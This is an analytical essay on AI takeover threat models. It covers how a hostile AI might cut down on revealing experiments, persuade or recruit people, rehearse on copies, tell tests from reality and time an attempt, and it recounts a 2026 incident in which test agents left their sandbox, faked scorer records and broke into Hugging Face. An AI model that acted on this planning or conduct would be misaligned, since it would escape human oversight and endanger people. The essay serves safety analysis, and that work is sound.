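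Computers play chess far better than people because human limits matter so much in the game. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tasks are rare. They argue that in many other tasks, trained people are already close to the limit because most of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster or persuader could remove. Their test cases are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. In a passage quoted by a reader on AI Snake Oil, then their newsletter, they predict that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at these tasks, especially humans working in teams.

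The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* treats these predictions as false or soon to be false. That is premature for forecasting. In the spring 2026 contest, a human team was still slightly ahead of the AI team, and the AI that won the summer cup did not face a team of professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts a tie, but there would also be a brief tie if AI were on its way past the best people, and the AI team's rise from −20 to −1 within a year fits that explanation too. If AI stays level with human teams for the next few years, their theory will look much stronger.

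The idea that experts are near the limit of persuasion now looks wrong, at least for written conversation. The narrower prediction about self-interest has not been disproved. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in advance to tests that use small charitable gifts, because people often give to charity without much persuasion. That objection also applies to the Save the Children experiment, where the most anyone could lose was £1.

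However, a hostile AI might seldom need people to act against what they see as their interests. It could offer a technician a well-paid job and an official a policy that voters liked. Neither would have to know what the AI wanted in return. An experiment on whether people will make a sacrifice would be poor evidence of how many would accept such an offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not rest entirely on the two predictions. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they write that their main claim is about how AI and society affect each other, not about any particular result. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that claim as well. It rejects the views that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people can keep AI under control without giving it acceptable goals.

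### Crowds, officials and conspirators

The persuasion experiments measure how far conversations move average opinion. Moving the average could be enough for an AI that wanted a law to pass or a party to win, as long as it could reach many people shortly before they voted. Errors in predicting individuals partly cancel across a large group, which is also why simulated respondents are better at predicting average answers than a particular person's answers.

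A plan that depends on one official leaves less room for error. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely, and an AI with a single target needs to know how that person would respond. Among people who had first opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. If a plan needed three such people to change their minds, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of doing so, it would work about 11 per cent of the time.

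Even that figure comes from people who had nothing at stake. An official would have colleagues, legal duties and perhaps a direct order to refuse. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already knew more about the subject. But an AI could study an official for years and try a different argument after a refusal. The closest evidence on predicting individuals comes from the digital-twin studies and the Fragile Families Challenge, which both suggest that such prediction is hard with the data the researchers had.

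No experiment has measured whether an AI could coordinate many people in secret. The people who refuse matter most, because they may report what they heard. Suppose 52 of every 100 people refuse and, to use an invented rate, one in ten of those tells somebody. Each approach then has about a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan. The AI would have a 59 per cent chance of staying hidden after ten approaches, and about half a per cent after a hundred. A careful AI would approach the most receptive people first to reduce this risk.

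Timothy B. Lee makes the same point about a secret robot army, in a reply to readers on Understanding AI. He assumes the AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. It would still need permits for its factories, and local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. Some of the people it hired would figure out what they were building and tell the government. If it moved to an empty island, it would first have to build ports and an airport, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could make small arms, but Lee doubts that they could make the heavy weapons needed to win a global war.

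One reader answered that an AI would not need conspirators. If it took over the software of an Amazon warehouse, the staff would pack and send whatever appeared on their screens, without knowing that anything had changed. The Manhattan Project offers some support for this. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people, and most of them did not know they were helping to make an atomic bomb. But the project had a wartime government to censor the newspapers and explain away its enormous factories, and Soviet spies still learned its secrets.

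## Ways to need fewer revealing experiments

An AI planning to take power can run fewer experiments that might give it away if it builds its plan from methods that already work, learns from jobs people have given it, practises on a copy of its target, or studies what happened when others tried something similar. It would still have to test some things on the real target.

### Familiar means

Much of the dispute about untested plans concerns nanotechnology, because Yudkowsky used it as his example. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doesn't rely on it when he argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity through their numbers and resources.

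Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that trained the AI could then run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

Karnofsky expects people to make most of the AI copies, because the copies are profitable. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow. They then acquire property and servers that nobody can easily shut down, perhaps with help from human allies, and build up their strength there. He sets aside why AIs would want this, and assumes they would cooperate with one another against people.

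Most of the scenario consists of things people already do, such as trading shares, renting buildings and finding security holes. But Karnofsky says the AIs might also develop advanced weapons, which could need as much testing as any other invention. His argument is stronger for the years of preparation than for the fight at the end.

A participant in a LessWrong discussion made a similar case for a superintelligence, adding that viruses would be the only "nanotech" it needed. They argued that it could earn or steal a lot of money within weeks, break into most of the world's computers, and get people to do the rest, including releasing new diseases, by hiring, bribing, persuading or threatening them. Another participant replied that the AI would then destroy the infrastructure it depended on, because electricity grids would fail within days of a collapse and robots need spare parts from long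 supply chains.

The first participant answered with a deliberately small example in which everybody has died and one AI, as able as a brilliant human scientist, runs on a single chip with its own solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last for 30 years and chips for decades, so the AI could collect more of both from empty houses and run another copy of itself on each chip it found. For about $20,000, students have already built remote-controlled robots that can cook a meal. The AI might take a long time to make new chips, but it would face no time pressure from people.

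The opponent had overlooked the solar panel and conceded that an AI in that position could rebuild industry "painfully and slowly". They still disagreed about how quickly an AI could reach such a position while people were alive to stop it. The opponent thought killing people was not the hard part of a takeover, and that automating enough of the economy to do without them would take months or years. The weapon in the scenario would also be untested. Even if its makers used familiar techniques, they could only predict its effect on the whole human population.

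Familiar parts can also fail in new combinations. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 moved sideways faster, which produced a number too large for the program to store. The engineers could have caught the fault on the ground by running the software with Ariane 5's expected flight path.

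The number of possible clashes between parts of a plan grows faster than the number of parts. Suppose, using invented figures, that each part works 99 per cent of the time, that any two parts have a 0.5 per cent chance of interfering fatally, and that all these chances are independent.

| Parts | Pairs of parts | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 45 | 72% |
| 20 | 190 | 32% |
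| 30 | 435 | 8% |

A planner that relies on familiar means therefore has good reason to keep its plan short. It can also keep the parts from affecting one another, or use a closed-loop plan to repair clashes as they appear. Familiar parts do little to hide the plan if their scale is unusual. For example, renting a tenth of the world's servers would attract attention, even though renting one does not. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, because civil wars and revolutions also give warnings and then break out quickly.

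### Learning on the job

An AI with a job can learn through its ordinary work what it might otherwise need revealing experiments to find out, and much of this knowledge isn't in textbooks. A system that runs a laboratory learns which instruments drift out of adjustment and which suppliers send impure chemicals. One that handles a company's purchasing learns how large an order can be before a manager has to approve it.

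Sokolsky's forecast and Reed's argument both suggest that an AI could become very capable this way without having to hide its experiments. But people would set the pace of its learning, because they decide which jobs to delegate, how long to run a trial, and whether to renew the contract. *Contra EY* illustrates how many people an AI would have to work with by describing what goes into a pencil, including graphite from Sri Lanka, wood, lacquer, rubber, and the saws, ships and railways that produce and move them. To control such a chain through authorised work, an AI would need thousands of firms to give it access.

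The AI also has to retain what it learns from the work. A language model usually starts each job with no memory of earlier ones, and later copies learn from its experience only if somebody keeps notes for them or uses the records in training. Companies do both to improve their products. But a company that chooses what its models remember and train on has some control over what they learn.

Security work might come close to teaching an AI how people fight back, which ordinary jobs would not do. Companies hire attackers to test their defences, and AI systems now do some of this work. After its agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, OpenAI recommended in its technical report that organisations continually have their own AI agents try to break their protections. An AI with that job would learn how its employer's defences work by attacking them with permission.

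Such practice loses some of its value once the AI reports what it found, because the employer repairs the weakness. The AI could leave a weakness out of its report, but another tester might then find it, and somebody might ask why the first had missed it. The exercise also stops short of a real conflict, so the tester doesn't find out what the government would do after a successful attack.

Authorised work hides an AI's aim much better than it hides its abilities. Employers, customers and rivals all see what the AI can do and can strengthen their defences accordingly. They also collect years of records about how it behaves. Someone who later becomes suspicious can search those records. An AI that had planned everything internally would have left far fewer.

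### Rehearsal on a copy

A *rehearsal* is practice on a copy of the real target or a stand-in for it. The best-known example in computer security comes from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear complex on centrifuges nearly identical to Iran's. The Americans had obtained centrifuges of the same type from Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The newspaper later reported that the attackers had first used a separate program to map the computers inside the Natanz plant. They needed the map to know what to copy. Rehearsal therefore didn't remove the need to examine the real plant, though mapping its computers was less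 conspicuous than breaking its centrifuges.

By one estimate, Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. It also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant, where a security company in Belarus discovered it in 2010. Researchers soon worked out what it did and published their findings. The rehearsal had apparently shown that the worm could destroy centrifuges, but not where it would spread once people carried it on their laptops.

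Software is the easiest target to rehearse on because identical copies of a program behave the same way given the same inputs and environment. Anyone can get a copy of many widely used programs without contacting the people who rely on them. Practicing on that copy can work as well as practicing on the real program, as the attack on KataGo showed.

A working computer system contains more than its programs, however. Its owners choose their own settings, other machines send it messages, and administrators install updates, so a copy made last month can be wrong in a detail that matters. The copy also doesn't include the people who watch the original.

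Nobody can copy an organisation in this way. Much of its behaviour depends on its employees' memories, friendships and grudges, which even they could not fully describe. An AI could imitate the employees with language models, but simulated people still predict real individuals poorly. It could also run an exercise with human volunteers, but they would know that nothing was at stake. Rehearsing a plan on a whole public is even harder, because millions of people influence one another.

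Rehearsing on a copy could teach an AI a lot about the technical part of a plan, but not much about how people would respond. The AI would still risk detection, mainly when finding out what to copy and when acquiring the copy. The risk from acquiring it ranges from tiny for a free program to large for a hall full of centrifuges.

### Other people's attempts

An AI can also learn from risks that others took, by reading accident reports, court judgments, military histories and companies' accounts of how criminals broke into their computers. These describe how real people responded to real threats, which neither authorised work nor rehearsal can fully reproduce, and reading them doesn't arouse suspicion.

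The most relevant records are probably those of coups, in which a small group tries to take over a state from within. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least a week. Later plotters could study many earlier coups and knew their own countries well, but the overall success rate was still only about half. However, these plotters were human and many must have acted in haste, whereas an AI could study all 457 cases more carefully than any of them did.

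An AI that studied past coups would still have to decide which lessons applied to it. Coup plotters usually command soldiers, and officials who obey them afterwards expect to keep their jobs under another human government. Nobody knows whether officials would accept an AI in the same way. The records are also uneven, because historians know most about the attempts that became public. Conspiracies that failed quietly, or succeeded without anyone recognising them, may be missing.

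People learn from the same records. After a published break-in, companies repair the weakness the intruder used, so the method an AI reads about may no longer work. The outcome then depends on who learns faster. An AI might read every new report within minutes, while some companies take months to install an update. But defenders have information they never publish, and after a serious attempt they can redesign the whole system instead of repairing one fault.

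If several AIs wanted power, they could also learn from one another's failures. The AI that failed would suffer most of the consequences, although a failure that frightened people enough might lead them to restrict every similar system.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did much of this learning from one another during a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting power, but the incident gives unusually detailed evidence of how present systems use trial and error.

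OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known software fault into a working attack. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet, but they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

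*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is the fullest outside account, written by staff of METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they wanted to help the group's research into cheating.

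Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's view that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

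### How much the agents relied on trial and error

The agents relied heavily on trial and error. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions they took over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), most failed, but together they gradually opened a path. Once the agents could run commands on one of the company's servers, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

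The agents were sometimes cautious. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a potentially destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used an option that checks the command without carrying it out. This let the agents partly test their next step on the real system without taking it.

Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that risked damaging their own test environments to gain information for the others. Such damage would almost certainly make an agent fail its task, so an agent working alone had good reason to avoid the risk. Some agents recruited volunteers, looking for those that had little working time left or had already spoiled their own chances of success. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs, but the group kept what they had learned.

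This gives a group of agents many attempts even if each agent has only one, but it stops working if people respond to one agent's failure by shutting down every copy. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, after its agents had been experimenting for weeks.

According to Greenblatt's shorter summary of the investigation (2026), the agents found within four hours a cheat that would work on every task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days looking for a way around that check, and attacked another company for clues about it. OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the first cheat would probably have worked.

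Hundreds of capable agents reasoned at length and shared what they found, yet failed to correct a false belief about their own situation. The obvious experiment was to submit a cheated answer and look at the score, but an agent's run ended when it submitted, so it could not tell the others the result. A planner with a single real attempt would face the same difficulty, because it could learn a great deal about what leads up to the attempt and still be wrong about what happens afterwards.

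### How people found out

People noticed parts of what the agents were doing several times before anyone understood it. The dates of events inside OpenAI come from its own report, because the outside investigators had agreed not to assess the company's response.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training, and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and getting forbidden internet access |
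| 26 June to 4 July | Took control of the shared software store and overloaded it | After an alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue. After another on 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline |
| 8 to 13 July | Started a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July |
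| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation, which connected its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face stopped the intruders about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet and more than two months after the first notes in May. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and investigators connected this activity to the break-in by comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

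An alert therefore doesn't necessarily expose an actor's aim. On 27 June the staff correctly traced the suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability. Such a test gives the activity an innocent explanation, which may be why they did not stop it. OpenAI says the incident-response leaders did not recognise the message board's significance even after the July outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

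If each action counted as a trial with the invented 1 per cent risk of discovery, an intruder would have an even chance of being discovered within 69 actions. The agents took about 17,600 actions before Hugging Face shut them out, which corresponds roughly to a risk of 0.006 per cent per action. But a single command is much smaller than an experiment. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups, and counting each group as a trial instead gives a risk of about 0.016 per cent.

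The risk of each action also depended on the others, because actions that look harmless one at a time can together give an intruder away. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's detection system uses a language model to sort security signals, and that it found the intrusion by connecting several of them. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A second group of agents using the same methods would probably have less time before someone responded.

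Agents also benefited from earlier agents' work. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found keys and code that others had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator access, repeating few of the original experiments. OpenAI also reports that the main model was in training while the first message board existed, and that its training sometimes rewarded it for probing its surroundings in ways nobody had intended. The model may therefore have learned some of what it used against Hugging Face through practice that OpenAI unknowingly provided.

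### What the incident says about a hidden actor

The agents made little effort to hide from people, but they looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. In every case the researchers saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer. All the faked entries the researchers noticed were small tests, though they might have missed better fakes.

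An AI trying to stay hidden would presumably experiment much less and avoid overloading a shared system that its makers used every day. It would also probably face better defences than these agents did. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its public products could reduce the tendency to attack computer systems during the test by more than a hundredfold. The incident shows that current systems can learn a great deal by trial and error before anyone stops them, but it doesn't show how much a careful AI could learn in secret.

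One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The attack gave people a warning, as critics of untested takeover plans would expect, but the earlier signs had not stopped the agents. Karnofsky had predicted in 2022 that people would occasionally catch AI systems stealing or exploiting security holes and would go on using AI.

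Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during testing. Nobody can tell from such announcements how many incidents went unnoticed. Ten known cases could be ten out of eleven or ten out of a thousand. OpenAI has since searched the records of millions of earlier runs and found cheating and unauthorised messages that it had missed at the time. The results give some idea of what the company's monitoring used to overlook, but OpenAI was looking for the kinds of behaviour it had learned to recognise from the July incident.

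## Acting on an untested plan, testing more, or waiting

An AI that wanted power could learn from its job, from a copy of its target and from other people's failures, and still be unsure whether its plan would work. It could then act anyway, run more tests and risk discovery, or wait. Its choice would depend on the plan's chance of success and how much the AI has to lose.

### How good a chance is good enough

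Suppose success is worth 1 to the actor, failure is worth 0, and not acting is worth *v*. If the plan works with probability *p*, acting is worth *p* on average. An actor that wants the highest average value therefore goes ahead only if *p* is greater than *v*. If *v* is 0.8, the plan must have a better than 80 per cent chance of working.

This scale also accounts for how bad failure would be. Suppose an AI values control at 100 points, its present situation at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. Then *v* is 0.6. If it instead valued failure at −100, *v* would rise to 0.8, because its present situation would be 160 points above failure on a 200-point scale.

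In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the choice into five factors: the chance of success, how satisfied the AI would be with its best alternative to a takeover, how much it would value being in control, how much it would dislike what it had to do on the way, and how much it would dislike failing. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that a takeover would be very easy. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Because the extra certainty is worth almost nothing, this makes sense only if a takeover takes almost no effort and is almost sure to work. An AI with a *v* of 0.99 would act on a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but not on a 95 per cent chance.

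An AI that expects people to replace it soon has less to lose. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes an agent that people may shut down, and that can make a one-time sacrifice to try to secure permanent control. Suppose such an agent earns one point per step and values each step 1 per cent less than the one before. Permanent control would be worth 100 points, before subtracting what the agent gave up to get it. With a 0.1 per cent chance of being shut down at each step, carrying on would be worth about 91 points. At 1 per cent it would be worth 50, and at 10 per cent only 9. So *v* would fall from 0.91 to 0.09.

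Rival systems can lower *v* in the same way, because another AI with different goals might take control first. But they might also help people catch the actor, which would lower *p* as well.

People could try to raise *v* by giving well-behaved AI systems more of what they want. One commenter on Carlsmith's framework doubts this would work, expecting misaligned AIs to have goals so unlike ours that they would value their best peaceful option at close to zero. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, is less worried about a takeover, partly because seizing power by force has drawbacks too.

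If the first commenter is right, an AI might act even with a very poor chance of success. But it would still have a reason to wait if its chances were improving, because *v* includes the value of being able to act later.

### When another test is worth the risk

Testing can improve a plan, but it can also expose the actor. The following figures are purely illustrative. A plan starts with a 40 per cent chance of success, and each test halves the remaining chance of failure. People discover each test with probability *d*, which ends the attempt and leaves the actor with nothing. After *n* tests, the overall chance of staying hidden and then succeeding is

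(1 − *d*)ⁿ × (1 − 0.6 / 2ⁿ)

| Tests | Plan's chance if nobody discovers it | Overall, *d* = 1% | Overall, *d* = 10% | Overall, *d* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | **40%** | **40%** |
| 1 | 70% | 69% | 63% | 35% |
| 2 | 85% | 83% | **69%** | 21% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 90% | 67% | 12% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 92% | 63% | 6% |
| 5 | 98.1% | **93%** | 58% | 3% |
| 6 | 99.1% | 93% | 53% | 2% |

The best number of tests is five when *d* is 1 per cent (six is very slightly worse), two when *d* is 10 per cent, and none when *d* is 50 per cent. The first test is worth running only if *d* is below about 43 per cent, and the third only if *d* is below about 8 per cent, because less risk of failure remains for later tests to remove.

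If *v* is 80 per cent, only the actor with the 1 per cent risk goes ahead. The actor with the 10 per cent risk has at best a 69 per cent chance, so it never starts. But if it had already come through two tests for some other reason, it would have an 85 per cent chance and would act. Authorised work therefore matters a great deal, because an employer who asks an AI to run those tests removes the risk that would have deterred it.

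The most important assumption is that the actor can test for every cause of failure. Suppose that 20 of the initial 60 percentage points of failure come from how people would respond to an open contest, which the actor can't test beforehand. Even unlimited testing with no risk of discovery could then raise the plan's chance of success only to 80 per cent. With *d* at 1 per cent, five tests are still best, but they give an overall chance of success of only 75 per cent, so neither actor would go ahead.

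The example also assumes that tests improve the plan but never lead the actor to drop it. A different kind of test might perfectly reveal whether the plan would work without improving it, with a 10 per cent risk of discovery. An actor with a *v* of 0.7 would not act on a plan with a 40 per cent chance of success, but it would run this test once. It would have a 36 per cent chance of learning in secret that the plan works, and a 54 per cent chance of learning in secret that it doesn't and returning to a situation worth 0.7. Together these prospects are worth about 0.74. An actor with a *v* of 0.8 would find the test slightly too risky.

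In both examples, each test is equally likely to be discovered, and discovery is as bad as failure. More testing would be worthwhile if people responded to a suspicious test with only a warning, but less would be worthwhile if the first test made them more watchful.

### Trusting an untested estimate

The actor in these examples knows its chances exactly, but a real one would have to estimate them and know how far to trust the estimate. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if the things it calls 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time. Carlsmith assumes that an AI considering a takeover is at least decently calibrated, but the AI could not check its calibration against earlier takeovers.

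An AI that has made thousands of forecasts at work, about deliveries, software faults and sales, could check how well calibrated they were. It might also consult the mixed record of first attempts in engineering. But it would have to guess how much worse its forecasts would be in an open conflict, and the optimizer's curse would tend to make its favourite plan look better than it was.

Suppose the AI calculates that its plan has a 90 per cent chance of success, but thinks there is an even chance that its world model misses something important, in which case the true chance is 30 per cent. Its overall chance of success is then 60 per cent. More computing can make the 90 per cent figure more precise without showing whether the model is right. If the AI needed an 80 per cent chance of success before acting, it would have to wait or find a way to test the model.

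The opportunity might also be a test. People who test AI systems sometimes set up a fake opportunity, such as an unguarded password, to see whether an AI will take it. If a plan would work 90 per cent of the time in a real situation, but the AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is being tested, the plan's estimated chance of success falls to 63 per cent. People can therefore deter an AI without catching it, as long as it can't reliably tell tests from reality.

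The same doubt makes the tests less informative, because a hostile AI that suspects a trap behaves well, just as a harmless one does. Testers learn the most when the AI believes the opportunity is real, but then the test does nothing to deter it.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's warning about the "first critical try" is about *alignment*, the work of giving AI systems goals that people can accept. He argues that people will at some point run an AI capable of killing everyone, and that if its goals are wrong then, nobody will survive to correct the mistake.

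Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties this idea to the first moment when an AI would succeed if it tried to take over. From then on, people's safety depends on the AI's goals, and they won't necessarily know that the moment has come. But Carlsmith thinks having only one try is not alarming in itself. If a new bottle of water were poisoned, someone who drank from it would not get to learn from the mistake, yet the risk of drinking from a new bottle is tiny. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough.

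Carlsmith thinks people could sometimes avoid having a critical try by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no AI could take over alone. It would be harder to prevent several AIs from taking over together, because people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others. Many AIs might also overwhelm people without coordinating if they all sought power within the same short period, perhaps during a war.

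Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), replies to people who think that practice on weaker systems removes the problem. One of his examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the long flight, collected in the feed lines, and exploded as the spacecraft prepared to use its engine.

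NASA knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Yudkowsky concludes that a project can benefit greatly from practice and still be destroyed by something it faces for the first time.

He argues that experiments on weaker AIs won't teach people enough, because an AI that is safe to test can't defeat its testers, and if it reasons well it knows this. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. A commenter adds that realistic tests are much easier to build for rockets and cars, because they don't try to work out whether they are being tested.

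Other commenters reply that learning from weaker systems is a matter of degree, and that examples from spaceflight can't settle how much people can learn. Mars Observer shows that a small difference between testing and real use can be fatal, but not how often this happens, and Yudkowsky chose it because it failed.

### Does the AI get only one try too?

One reader of *Irretrievability* asked whether the same argument applies to an AI attempting a takeover. If first attempts at difficult, unfamiliar things usually fail, the first takeover attempt should usually fail too.

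People and the AI face a similar problem, because both eventually have to act in conditions that differ from all their practice. People can test their alignment methods only on AIs that can't yet take over, and the AI can test its plan only on people who don't yet know they are in a contest.

But the two sides in a contest usually can't both fail. One commenter points out that the attacker and the defender in a war each get only one attempt, and a side needs only to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponent. Yudkowsky uses France's defeat in 1940 as an example of a plan failing its only real trial, but Germany's plan to attack through the Ardennes forest was equally untested, and it worked.

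Another commenter notes that a single contest gives the weaker side a better chance than a series would. For instance, a player who wins 70 per cent of games wins a best-of-five match about 84 per cent of the time. A single contest would therefore help people if the AI were stronger.

A third commenter thinks the gap in ability could be so large that having only one try wouldn't matter, just as an adult who must beat a baby in a single game of chess doesn't face a hard problem. The reader who had asked the question replied that a computer can check chess moves without playing anyone, whereas many of society's reactions are poorly understood. The reader also doubted that the first AI to attempt a takeover could predict those reactions perfectly. The two disagree about how capable that first AI would be, which the one-try argument can't determine.

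People and the AI also face different tasks. People fail if they build an AI that wants power, but that failure leads to a takeover only if the AI then succeeds in taking power. As an invented example, if people had a one in three chance of failing and the AI then had a one in two chance of succeeding, the chance of a takeover would be one in six.

Carlsmith's definition leaves less room for this, because it starts the critical try at the point where a takeover attempt *would* succeed. He says in a footnote that this is a simplification, and that there may be a succession of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last. Under this definition, the difficulty of untested plans is a reason to expect that point to come later, but it doesn't protect people once an AI has passed it.

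### Choosing the moment, recognising it, and recovering

A hidden AI can usually choose when to make its first real attempt. It can wait for a war or a change of government, or for people to rely on it more. It can also call off an attempt that looks too risky, which Mars Observer's engineers could not do after launch.

This advantage is limited because people decide when to train a stronger model, replace the present one, or cut off its access, and they may do so for reasons unrelated to any suspicion. The AI might then have to choose between a poorly prepared attempt and none. People can also change their security without notice, which can make the AI's old estimate of its chance of success useless.

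The AI has a clearer advantage in knowing that the contest has begun, because people may approve a routine job without realising that it gives the AI the final thing it needs. But the AI may be wrong about whether it has a real opportunity, and the July 2026 agents show how long capable systems can hold a false belief about what people are checking.

Opinions differ on who could recover from failure. One commenter on *Irretrievability* imagines an AI that releases a disease which doesn't work as intended. If nobody notices, the AI can try something else, and if people do notice, it may already have copied itself somewhere they don't know about. Another commenter guesses that an AI might get between 10 and 1,000 tries, though many of these would be hidden preparations rather than first real attempts.

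Means of recovery can fail too. Engineers could send new software to the Viking 1 lander, but a 1982 update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. An AI that relied on hidden copies could lose them all through one mistake. The equivalent mistake for people would be to lose the ability to switch an AI off.

An AI might also see little benefit in a later attempt by another AI. If the later AI had different goals, its victory could be almost as bad for the first AI as a human victory. People could lose to either AI, even one that failed to achieve its own goals, for example because it killed everyone but could not keep its power supply running.

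### Attempts that come too early

titotal has argued that the most competent AI may not be the first to act. If many AIs secretly plan takeovers and each must estimate when it will be ready, the one that most underestimates the difficulty will move first. Its failure would warn people about the rest.

titotal illustrated this with a simple simulation of 1,000 hostile AIs. Each actually needs 10 years to prepare, and their estimates average 10 years with a standard deviation of 2. The first attack typically came after about 3.8 years. With only 10 AIs, it typically came after about 7.5 years, still too early. With three, it sometimes came on time.

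The result depends on the AIs making different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all produce nearly the same estimate, in which case the simulation should count them as one AI. The simulation also leaves out *v*. A very cautious AI could delay its attack until it was almost certain of success, so even a large error would not make it act too soon. titotal accepts that some AIs might do this but doubts that all would, since an AI facing replacement may have little to gain by waiting.

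Rapid progress could also prevent the warning. In another version, titotal spread the arrival of new AIs over 50 years. The time needed for a takeover fell from 100 years for the earliest AIs to one year for the latest, and later AIs made much more accurate estimates. The capable late AIs finished first, while the weak early ones were still preparing. When titotal cut the initial 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. titotal also concedes that an AI whose abilities grew extremely fast could go from harmless to unstoppable without an intermediate stage.

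One AI's early attempt to take power might prompt others to act. If they expected a crackdown, they would have less reason to wait, and some might act on plans they had previously thought too weak. This could expose several hostile systems at once, but it could also overwhelm the people responding to the first attempt. Carlsmith describes this second outcome as one kind of uncoordinated takeover.

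The main objection to relying on such warnings is that a failed attempt by a weak AI doesn't test what a more capable AI would do. Suppose a hostile AI has a 40 per cent chance of success and a *v* of 0.6. It will behave well, so people can't tell it from a harmless AI. If a later version with the same goals had a 90 per cent chance, it would act.

People can still learn from early failures that a training method produces AIs that want power, how those AIs try to get it, and which alarms work. Investigators may be able to apply some of this to later systems. But if a company retrains an AI until it stops making attempts, the AI may have lost the wish for power or only learned to wait for a better chance of success. Removing only the systems that act early would also leave the more patient ones in use.

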